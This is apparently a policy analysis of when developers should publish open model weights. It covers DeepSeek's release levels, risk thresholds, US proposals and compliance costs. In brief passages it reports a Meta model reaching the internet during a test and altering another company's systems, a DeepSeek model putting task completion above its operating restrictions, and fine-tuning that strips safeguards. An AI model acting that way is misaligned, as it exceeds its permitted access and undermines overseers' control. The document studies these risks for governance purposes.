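- N is the number of attempts to misuse the model in a year.
- f is the share of attempts that the host's controls stop.
- c is the released model's score, from 0 to 100, on a test of some dangerous skill.
- u is the number of points that fine-tuning can add.
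- h is the chance that an attempt causes severe harm if nothing stops it. It depends on the score after fine-tuning.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that h is 1 in 100,000 at a score of 70 and rises tenfold with every 20 points, and that society will tolerate at most 0.001 expected incidents a year.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
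| Share that controls stop | 90 percent | 0 |
| Attempts that get through | 100 | 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable chance of harm per attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Score that gives this chance | 70 | 50 |
| Points that fine-tuning adds | 0 | 5 |
| Highest tolerable score for the released model | 70 | 45 |

Under these assumptions, the developer could host a model that scored 60 but should not publish its weights.

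The size of the gap depends mostly on how well hosted controls work. If they stopped only half of all attempts, the limit for the hosted model would fall from 70 to about 56, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 11. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between hosted and open models is less sharp in practice, because customers have also used hosted fine-tuning services to override a model's safeguards. But poor hosted controls are a reason to lower the threshold for hosted models, and they don't make open weights any safer.

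Greater resilience would raise the open-weight limit. If defenders used the open model to improve their systems and halved the chance that an attempt succeeded, the limit would rise by about 6 points, to 51. Tse and colleagues think collective safety work might let developers raise their thresholds over time. But before publishing the weights, a developer would need evidence that the defences were already working.

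A developer also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. If it has tested an adversarially fine-tuned version of the model, that version's score already includes the extra 5 points, so the developer should compare it with 50 rather than 45. The remaining 20 points reflect the loss of hosted controls, which no test of the model's abilities can measure.

The developer will never know these quantities exactly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman and co-authors, advises developers to leave a margin of safety for uncertain evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite it and explain that open weights need a different margin because few safeguards remain after release. In the illustration, a developer that feared that fine-tuning might add 10 points instead of 5 would stop at 40.

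### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues use the results to place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, residual risk is broadly acceptable both for the released model and for versions that others might make, including malicious versions. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and whatever monitoring is still possible. A model in the red zone has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones its release until the model has been evaluated again.

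The yellow zone is for models whose risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. A developer of open weights can't rely on a host's controls, so it has to restrict the release. It can open access in stages, let only vetted researchers use the model, limit downloads to approved users, or offer an API while it evaluates the weights.

These options give a developer time, but none of them makes a yellow model safe to publish in full. Once anyone can download the weights, the restrictions that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. The last stage, full publication, therefore makes sense only if new evidence or better defences have moved the model into the green zone. Limiting downloads to approved users is also unreliable, as Meta found when its first LLaMA weights leaked. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

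The evidence for placing a model in a zone is also weaker for open weights, because fine-tuning can remove safety training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report a wider range of uncertainty around residual risk than they would for a hosted model. They consider testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. They also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training, tools or release method, such as a move from an API to downloadable weights.

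### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on 3 December. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and did not treat openness itself as a risk. It listed the benefits as faster research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data and defences that users can adapt. Tse and colleagues list the same benefits in the same order, so DeepSeek may well have drawn on their framework, though it chose a different way to sort models.

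DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the best models at the global frontier. IT之家 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three levels.

| Level | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety evaluations |
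| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; otherwise it does not publish |

DeepSeek assigns separate levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. An overall ranking would hide some dangers, because a model can trail the leaders in general and still be unusually good at one harmful task. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek's decision to include it seems more cautious, since a host could shut down a model it noticed evading control, but nobody could shut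 down every downloaded copy.

Even within one area, the level may depend on which test DeepSeek uses. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowly beat two leading closed models at finding known software flaws but trailed both by more than 20 points at building exploits. If those models were the reference, the first test would have put GLM-5.3 at L3 and the second at L2. A company that wants to publish has a reason to prefer the test that gives the lower level, so the policy gives more assurance if DeepSeek chooses its tests before it sees the results.

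Exame explains that DeepSeek approves weights and hosted services separately, so permission to offer a model through its website or an API does not automatically allow it to publish the weights. A business might therefore be able to use a new model on DeepSeek's servers but not install it on its own machines. This applies Tse and colleagues' main point, that the same model can be acceptable through one channel and too dangerous through another.

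According to 观察者网, DeepSeek tests every model it is considering releasing for download in all four areas, without the safeguards of its online service. Press accounts of the policy do not mention that DeepSeek also fine-tunes the models to remove their trained refusals. A margin at L3 has to cover the capability an attacker could add, so DeepSeek would need a test like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss to support its estimate.

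The policy provides for evaluating what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose developer controls further training. It should count for less in deciding whether to publish weights, because an attacker can change a model's inclinations far more easily than its abilities.

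### Who decides and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to supervise the policy, which requires the committee to approve any release of weights at L2 or above. The committee has a chair, two vice-chairs and at least four other members. Its members come from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts when it sees a need. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

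Because the members come from different departments, the people who built a model are less likely to approve it alone. But all the regular members work for DeepSeek, and some of them have reasons to want a release on time. The policy describes no outside body that could overrule them.

Once DeepSeek publishes a model, outsiders with enough computing power can check some of the committee's work by running the relevant benchmarks on it and on the reference models, then judging whether DeepSeek assigned the right level. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI's independent assessment of DeepSeek's 4.1 version found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over restrictions on how it should operate. Such an assessment can inform only DeepSeek's next release.

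The safety margin is much harder to check. DeepSeek only has to document it internally, so outsiders may learn that the company considered its margin sufficient but not how large it was. OpenAI likewise kept its thresholds for gpt-oss secret. The EU's code requires signatories to explain their margins to the AI Office, but DeepSeek has not signed it.

Outsiders may also struggle to establish what DeepSeek has promised. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the file had disappeared from the company's website, and published screenshots of the page from both days. Others had saved copies. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the file to correct it, as companies sometimes do, so the removal does not show that it abandoned the policy. Until DeepSeek puts a version back, though, outsiders cannot be sure which rules it applies.

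### How small steps add up

Capability thresholds set relative to other models have the same weakness as marginal-risk comparisons when developers release a series of models. Each release that beats the strongest open-weight model becomes the baseline for the next one, even if the same company made both.

An example on the invented scale used above shows how far this can go. The strongest open-weight model starts at 30 and the frontier model at 48. Developers then release six open-weight models, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. The frontier also rises by 4 points between releases.

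| Release | Score | Strongest open-weight model before it | Frontier model | DeepSeek's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 30 | 48 | L2 |
| 2 | 38 | 34 | 52 | L2 |
| 3 | 42 | 38 | 56 | L2 |
| 4 | 46 | 42 | 60 | L2 |
| 5 | 50 | 46 | 64 | L2 |
| 6 | 54 | 50 | 68 | L2 |

A rule that allowed any release adding no more than 5 points would pass all six, although the total rise is 24 points. If the chance of harm still grows tenfold with every 20 points, each release multiplies the expected harm by about 1.6, and the six together multiply it by about 16:

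10^(4/20) ≈ 1.6

10^(24/20) ≈ 15.8

A fixed limit of 45 would stop the fourth release. With an extra margin of 5 points, it would stop the third as well.

The frontier reference moves too. A model that scored 54 at the beginning would have beaten the frontier model and gone straight to L3, where DeepSeek must show a safety margin before it publishes. By the sixth release, the same model would be 14 points below the frontier and count as L2, though it would be no less dangerous.

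### How far the red-line analysis prevents this

DeepSeek's policy is only partly relative, because all six models in the example would need a red-line analysis. According to 观察者网, the company takes its red lines from Framework 2.0 and defines them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The four risk areas have five red lines because Framework 2.0 has separate lines for chemical and biological risks. If DeepSeek compares a model's total residual risk with a fixed line, the analysis should stop the series at the fourth release, however small the step from the third.

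Several things could weaken that protection. A red line in Framework 2.0 describes an outcome, so DeepSeek has to judge which test score indicates that the outcome is likely enough to matter. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company relies on expert assessments that keep changing and sometimes conflict. DeepSeek intends to revise its rules as those assessments and international agreements develop. It should be able to correct a wrong red line, but if it moved the line a little before each release, it would in effect be using a relative rule again.

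The requirement to show a sufficient margin also appears only at L3. At L2, the committee could approve a model just below a red line if the company has done the analysis and applied strict safeguards. Fine-tuning might then remove those safeguards. DeepSeek could reduce this problem by requiring a margin at L2 too.

The largest gap is at L1, where DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis. Suppose DeepSeek withholds the fourth model because its score of 46 is over the limit of 45. Another company with no such policy then publishes a model that scores 54. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary evaluations even though it still crosses the same red line.

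The analysis can therefore stop DeepSeek from raising the open-weight reference past a red line itself, but not from following another company across it. It also does not constrain the series as a whole if other developers have weaker rules. Tse and colleagues add a safeguard that would help here by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative rise in capability has shifted the appropriate threshold for release, in addition to assessing each model on its own.

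### The case for relative levels

DeepSeek has a good reason to treat L1 leniently. If a model that scores 54 is already available, withholding one that scores 46 prevents little harm, because a capable attacker will use the better model. The hospitals, researchers and small companies that wanted DeepSeek's model would still go without it. Some might switch to a less careful developer's model, so the restriction could make things slightly worse.

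Relative levels are also practical because experts can usually agree on which of two models did better in a test, even though they disagree about how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe. A fixed score can become misleading when test questions leak into training data, or when better software helps a model do more with the same weights. Comparing two models under the same conditions reduces this problem because an easy test raises both scores, but it doesn't help if only one model has seen the questions.

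Tse and colleagues use relative capability only to decide how much checking a release needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, standardised tests for those that match them, and simpler checks for those well below. They still use the red lines to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which is better than basing that judgement on relative capability too.

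The argument that a weaker model adds nothing also has exceptions. A model with a lower score may run on much cheaper hardware, respond better to fine-tuning or be unusually good at one step of an attack. If it runs on a single rented processor while the stronger model needs a cluster, many more people can get the same kind of help from it. Comparing benchmark scores would not reveal this, but analysing who could use the model, as Tse and colleagues propose, should.

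Developers could keep the practical advantages of relative levels and avoid most of the drift by restricting which models can serve as the reference. DeepSeek might compare its models with the strongest open-weight model that had passed a full red-line analysis, instead of the strongest one published. A competitor's careless release would then no longer lower the standard. The EU's code similarly restricts which models can serve as a reference for a "similarly safe" one. *Beyond the Binary*, the survey from February 2026, proposed release tiers on a related principle, with a model's degree of openness depending on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

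Such a rule would sometimes require DeepSeek to withhold a model while attackers used a stronger one from another company. If only DeepSeek followed the rule, it would lose downloads with little immediate gain in safety. If the other leading developers of open weights accepted the same fixed line, none of them would publish the stronger model, and the best open-weight model would stay below the line until defences improved.

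## Delayed publication in the United States: the Manhattan Institute proposal

Under DeepSeek's policy, a model can become publishable simply because stronger models have appeared elsewhere. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, made a proposal that also relies on time passing. American laboratories would publish open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, after an independent risk evaluation of each, and would get protection from antitrust law in return. The federal government had apparently left open weights out of its own safety reviews.

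### Federal reviews without open weights

The Trump administration runs a voluntary programme to review the safety of AI models. On 13 August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little was known about the programme except that it apparently excluded both American and Chinese open-weight models. Because the programme is so secretive, the administration could have changed this exclusion since then without outsiders knowing.

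MacCarthy cites no official reason for the exclusion. He infers that it came partly from a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a start-up group, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that in July the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning them all. But officials would struggle to choose which models to ban without testing them.

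Federal evaluators test some open models. CAISI, the US testing centre, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive hacking without objection. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were released, which was too late to stop the release, though an assessment at that stage can still warn defenders.

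MacCarthy finds the exclusion illogical and uses Meta's models as an example. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests. He also rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, since people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs.

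That reply understates the difference, because a host can close the account of a customer who does this. A better answer is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards already removed.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail, and argues that Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would have to obey. A ban before publication could keep an American model off the internet altogether. If a Chinese model were already in circulation, banning it would make it harder to find and run, but would mostly affect law-abiding users.

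### Antitrust protection in return for weights

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI laboratories complain that this discourages them from cooperating on security. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly. A court could also treat agreements to slow development as a plan to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Critics doubt the companies' motives, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

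The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption to laboratories on the condition that they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once these versions have passed independent risk evaluations. The exemption would let the laboratories work together on safety and on preventing the theft or copying of their models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer wrote the plan, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*.

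Their main aim is to compete with China. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. The three scholars blame this partly on irregular American releases, which businesses cannot plan around. They also expect regular releases to lower prices, because any company with servers could host the models and compete for customers.

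They also expect a security benefit. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Attackers were on average 12 times more likely to hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models than agents built on two American closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. An honest business might therefore be safer if it switched to an American open model, but someone planning an attack would choose whichever model was most useful and remove its refusals.

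### What the bargain has to settle

The Manhattan Institute's summary of the plan does not specify an evaluator, a passing standard, a length of delay or a penalty for failure. How much assurance the plan provides depends on all four.

CAISI is an obvious candidate to evaluate the models, since it has already tested several open ones. Private evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have relevant experience too, but METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Congress could require that evaluators be free to publish a failing result.

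The standard for passing would have to cover what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. Because the plan is meant to match Chinese models, there would be pressure to pass any American model no more dangerous than the best Chinese one. The least careful Chinese developer would then in effect set the American standard, and successive releases could raise the permitted level of danger further, as they can with DeepSeek's levels.

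Penalties for failure are difficult to design. If a laboratory kept its antitrust protection after failing, it would have a reason to submit a model it expected to fail, since it could then cooperate with competitors without publishing the model. If it lost the protection, evaluators would come under pressure to pass doubtful models, and companies would have to stop cooperating on security just after someone had found a dangerous one. A sensible compromise would let a laboratory keep the protection for a limited time while it repaired the model or prepared a weaker version. Publication would then have to be postponed if the model had not passed by the scheduled date.

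Hedlin proposes a simpler incentive. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set criteria for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. No laboratory would have to publish anything. The plan still requires a good safety test, but a model failing it would not disrupt security cooperation between companies.

### How far open models trail closed ones

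A long delay could replace some of the control a developer loses by publishing. Defenders would have time to repair their systems, and other developers may publish similar capabilities in the meantime, so the eventual release would add less risk. Both effects depend on how far behind open models are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Each model had five attempts per task. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

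AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. The networks also have no active defenders, so they don't show how a model would perform against a well-protected company. AISI's researchers did little to improve the open models' performance, which probably made the models look slightly weaker than they are. The researchers also warn against applying the result to other skills, so the result cannot support a delay for models that are dangerous in biology.

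Estimates of the gap in general capability are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months, based on outside data. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of just over four months.

These averages may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploit development. But in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on two measures, and GLM-5.3's weights were public by the end of August, less than five months after that jump.

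### When rivals overtake a fixed delay

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a hosted model after *D* months, and the first rival open model with the same capability appears after *L* months. The capability becomes public after

min(*D*, *L*) months

Lengthening the delay (*D*) postpones that date only while *D* is shorter than the time a rival takes to catch up (*L*). If defenders need nine months to prepare and no rival catches up for fifteen, extending the delay from three months to nine gives them all the time they need. If a rival catches up after five months, defenders have only five months to prepare, even if the laboratory waits a year.

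AISI's results show how this would have worked for two Anthropic models. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the release dates below are hypothetical.

| Closed model and test | Open model that matched it | Weights after 3 months | Weights after 6 months | Weights after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), short tasks | GLM-5.2, 4 months later | 1 month before the rival | 2 months after | 8 months after |
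| Opus 4.5 (November 2025), short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 5 months later | 2 months before | 1 month after | 7 months after |
| Opus 4.5, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2, about 7 months later | About 4 months before | About 1 month before | About 5 months after |

A six-month delay for Opus 4.5 would have been longer than its short-task skills required, because DeepSeek's model already had them. But its ability to carry out a long attack would have become public about a month early. An evaluator would need to compare models skill by skill, since an average could hide the skill that matters.

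Two models with matching scores can also differ in how useful they are to an attacker, because one may cost much less to run. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who already has a cheap model gains little from an expensive one of the same ability. If the late release were the cheaper model, it could add considerable risk without adding any new ability.

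Defenders also have to use the time. If nobody repairs old software or improves the screening of DNA orders, even a year's delay only postpones the same danger. Congress could make the exemption depend on giving vetted defenders early access, which would help them more than a longer delay without it.

The example also shows that two of the proposal's aims conflict. An American release has to be better than the Chinese models available that day to attract users, which usually means publishing before they catch up, but it adds little marginal risk only if they have already caught up in every dangerous skill. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they must beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property.

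That zone exists if ordinary and dangerous abilities advance at different rates, and Kimi K3 offers some evidence that they do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that the model beat leading closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, even though it was well behind them at developing exploits. An American laboratory might likewise publish a model that was excellent at everyday programming but no better than existing open models at cyberattacks. The laboratory would have to show that fine-tuning could not easily close the gap, which is hard when the two skills overlap so much.

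A delay written into law would also become outdated. Eight months was in the middle of AISI's range for 2025 but beyond its range for mid-2026. A fixed minimum wait followed by a test of the actual model would be more reliable, because the wait guarantees defenders some time and could be extended based on the test results.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Opponents of restrictions had made their case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Google and Hugging Face. OpenAI joined within days, although two days before the letter Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as sharing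 Anthropic's wary position on open models.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified copies are difficult to trace. They oppose prohibition and argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. In their view, safety rules should address "real and demonstrated harms" rather than rest on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

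Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the point about defenders, which is a good argument against a long delay without early access. But waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for publishing weights, because by then the developer cannot recall them. The letter does not discuss a temporary delay or a compulsory test before release, and a signatory could accept either without supporting a ban.

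Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post that Willison (2026) identifies as *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. According to CBS News, he disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought it was at least as likely to make them harder to develop.

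Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article on the dispute, notes that the tests would apply whether or not a developer published the weights, and that all three measures suited Anthropic commercially. MacCarthy, who sells no models, takes a similar position on testing. None of Amodei's measures would impose a waiting period, so a developer whose open-weight model passed the tests could presumably publish it at once, before defenders had used the hosted version to prepare.

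## Whether heavy duties before release favour large developers

Mandatory safety tests cost a company like Anthropic little compared with what it spends on training, which is one reason critics distrust large laboratories that ask for them. They argue that evaluating a model, paying experts to attack it and having lawyers check the paperwork take a similar amount of work whether the model was cheap or expensive to train. These fixed costs therefore take a larger share of a small developer's budget, and if that share is big enough, small developers may stop publishing models. The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on which developers the law covers and how much testing it requires of them.

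### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the EU's AI Act, repeats estimates that complying costs up to €400,000 and raises development costs by up to 17 percent. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a study of AI systems from 2021, four years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect.

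The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the duties then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the total was about €824,000, made up of €362,500 for five extra staff over three months, €101,162 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was €1.41 million. Compliance therefore cost about 70 percent more for a model trained with 100 times the compute, and its share of total investment fell from 1.34 percent to 0.07 percent.

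The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible, but the smaller developer in its estimate was not very small. Of the €60.7 million it assigned to the cheaper model, €41.4 million was a year's staff pay, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Most of the rest was for buying hardware. A start-up with a small team and rented processors would spend far less on the model, but not much less on the tests.

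The estimate also leaves out the cost of extensive adversarial fine-tuning tests. That cost depends on the budget of the attacker being simulated, so it is the same for a small developer as for a large one.

The example below adds €1 million for fine-tuning. This figure is an assumption based on OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which considered an attacker with a seven-figure budget. The two model budgets are also assumed. The other costs are The Future Society's estimates for models trained with 10^24 and 10^26 operations.

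| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model budget (assumed) | €10 million | €1 billion |
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning test (assumed) | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Total | €1.82 million | €2.41 million |
| Share of model budget | 18.2 percent | 0.24 percent |

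The large developer has 100 times the small developer's budget and pays about a third more. Without the fine-tuning test, the small developer's share would be 8.2 percent.

The real gap may be wider, because a large company can reuse its methods on the next model while a small one hires consultants. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, gives an example from California's privacy rules. A 120-hour risk assessment costs $6,768 at the wages officials assumed, but $17,760 at a cybersecurity consultant's rate of $148 an hour.

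Rinehart also warns that official estimates of this kind are notoriously unreliable, and he tried using language models instead. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reports their estimates that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. That would cost $158,000 to $416,000 at the consultant's rate. The draft covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so even the higher figure is at most about 0.4 percent of the training cost. Such estimates are weak evidence, but these would have to be more than 20 times too low for compliance to reach 10 percent of the training cost.

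### Small, open and downstream developers

The example compares a small open-weight developer with a large one. Many complaints about release-time duties concern a different comparison, between open and closed developers. A duty that applied only to published weights would put even companies as large as Meta, Alibaba and Tencent at a disadvantage against smaller companies that keep their weights private.

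A closed developer pays for filters, monitoring and identity checks for as long as it hosts the model, and over several years this could cost more than one thorough test. But its customers' fees help cover those costs, whereas an open-weight developer pays for its tests before release and earns nothing directly from downloads. Staged release is especially awkward for a small open developer because the early stages require a hosted service. Z.ai already had one, but a university group that normally just uploads its files would have to build or rent one, choose partners and read the logs.

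Most companies that fine-tune other people's models have no duties under EU law, and would have had none under SB 1047, because their changes use too little compute or money. According to National Law Review, an early version of the RAISE Act also did not hold companies responsible for harms if they only post-trained a frontier model. The burden falls on the original developer instead, which was the issue in California's dispute over derivatives.

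These small companies could still lose if heavy duties led a large developer to stop publishing weights, because they would have no model to adapt. For most start-ups this is a more realistic danger than compliance costs, and exempting small developers from testing would not prevent it.

Informal rules could reach small developers as well. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026), which proposes voluntary energy reporting for modified models, considers the objection that a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice once funders, conferences or platforms adopt it. It replies that rough estimates are acceptable and that disclosure saves small teams from repeating expensive experiments. Disclosing safety tests has the same benefit, because if the original developer publishes a good fine-tuning result, everyone who builds on the model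 can use it.

### Where the law draws the line

The small developer in the example used a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would probably face none of the heavy duties in either place. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few small companies can raise.

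American states have moved from thresholds based on the model to thresholds based on the company's revenue. Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that the state's lawmakers agreed to replace their thresholds based on computing cost with a $500 million revenue requirement, like the one in California's SB 53. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers covered by both laws therefore have to run two procedures.

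Although revenue is a fair measure of what a company can afford, it is a poor guide to how capable the company's model is. A start-up can raise a lot of money from investors before it sells anything, and people can misuse its weights as easily as those of a profitable company.

Thresholds based on training cost or compute miss more models as training becomes cheaper. The CNAS (2024) think tank estimated that, at the trends of the time, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year:

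$100 million ÷ 4² ≈ $6 million after two years

If that rate held, a developer could match a model just large enough to be covered by SB 1047 with one that cost a sixteenth of the bill's minimum. Some advocates of regulation would add to the problem by letting the compute threshold rise over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, partly because a rising threshold would affect only a few frontier systems. Such a threshold would exempt small developers, but it would also exempt models whose capabilities were dangerous enough to regulate a few years earlier.

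*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any useful threshold is a compromise between what should be scrutinised and what regulators can measure. Companies can also influence the measurement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would exclude recomputations and discarded branches of training from compute counts. A developer could then omit a substantial part of its computation and stay below the threshold.

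Duties also jump suddenly when a company outgrows the EU's limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, though the German AI association KIBV (2026) points out that firms just above the limit have the same trouble complying and raising capital as firms just below it. The EU's 2026 amendments extended several concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). These concessions mostly concern high-risk AI systems, and larger companies still face the jump when they outgrow the new limit.

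### Concessions on paperwork

The EU's code of practice makes some allowance for small signatories that train a model with systemic risk. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they can give less detail in the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity require. They can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would have a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with giving researchers access after release.

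None of this lowers the standard for testing or release, which is right for open weights but limits the savings. In the example, documentation and quality management make up about a fifth of the small developer's bill. Even if the developer could skip both, the remaining costs would take 14.6 percent of its budget.

### The proportionality test in *Science*

Small developers can also argue from EU law, which bars regulators from imposing burdens out of proportion to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to testing AI models. The article grew out of workshops held by the AI Office, where its lead authors work, though they wrote in a personal capacity. A required evaluation has to pass three tests.

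- It must be suitable, meaning that it gives useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, tied to a specific risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It must be necessary, so the regulator cannot demand it if another evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, staff time and interference with the business.
- It must be balanced, so its burden must not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

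For the last test, Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity, how it releases the model, and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. A company that spent its whole budget on training and left nothing for safety work would presumably get little leniency. Being small is a reason to ask less of an open-weight developer, but publishing the weights is a reason to ask more, and the article gives no formula for combining the two.

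Mougan and colleagues suggest that evaluators start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For software vulnerabilities, they would begin with HonestCyberEval, which makes the task easy by showing the model the relevant code. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed against real software. If a model does well, the regulator can require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers many more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

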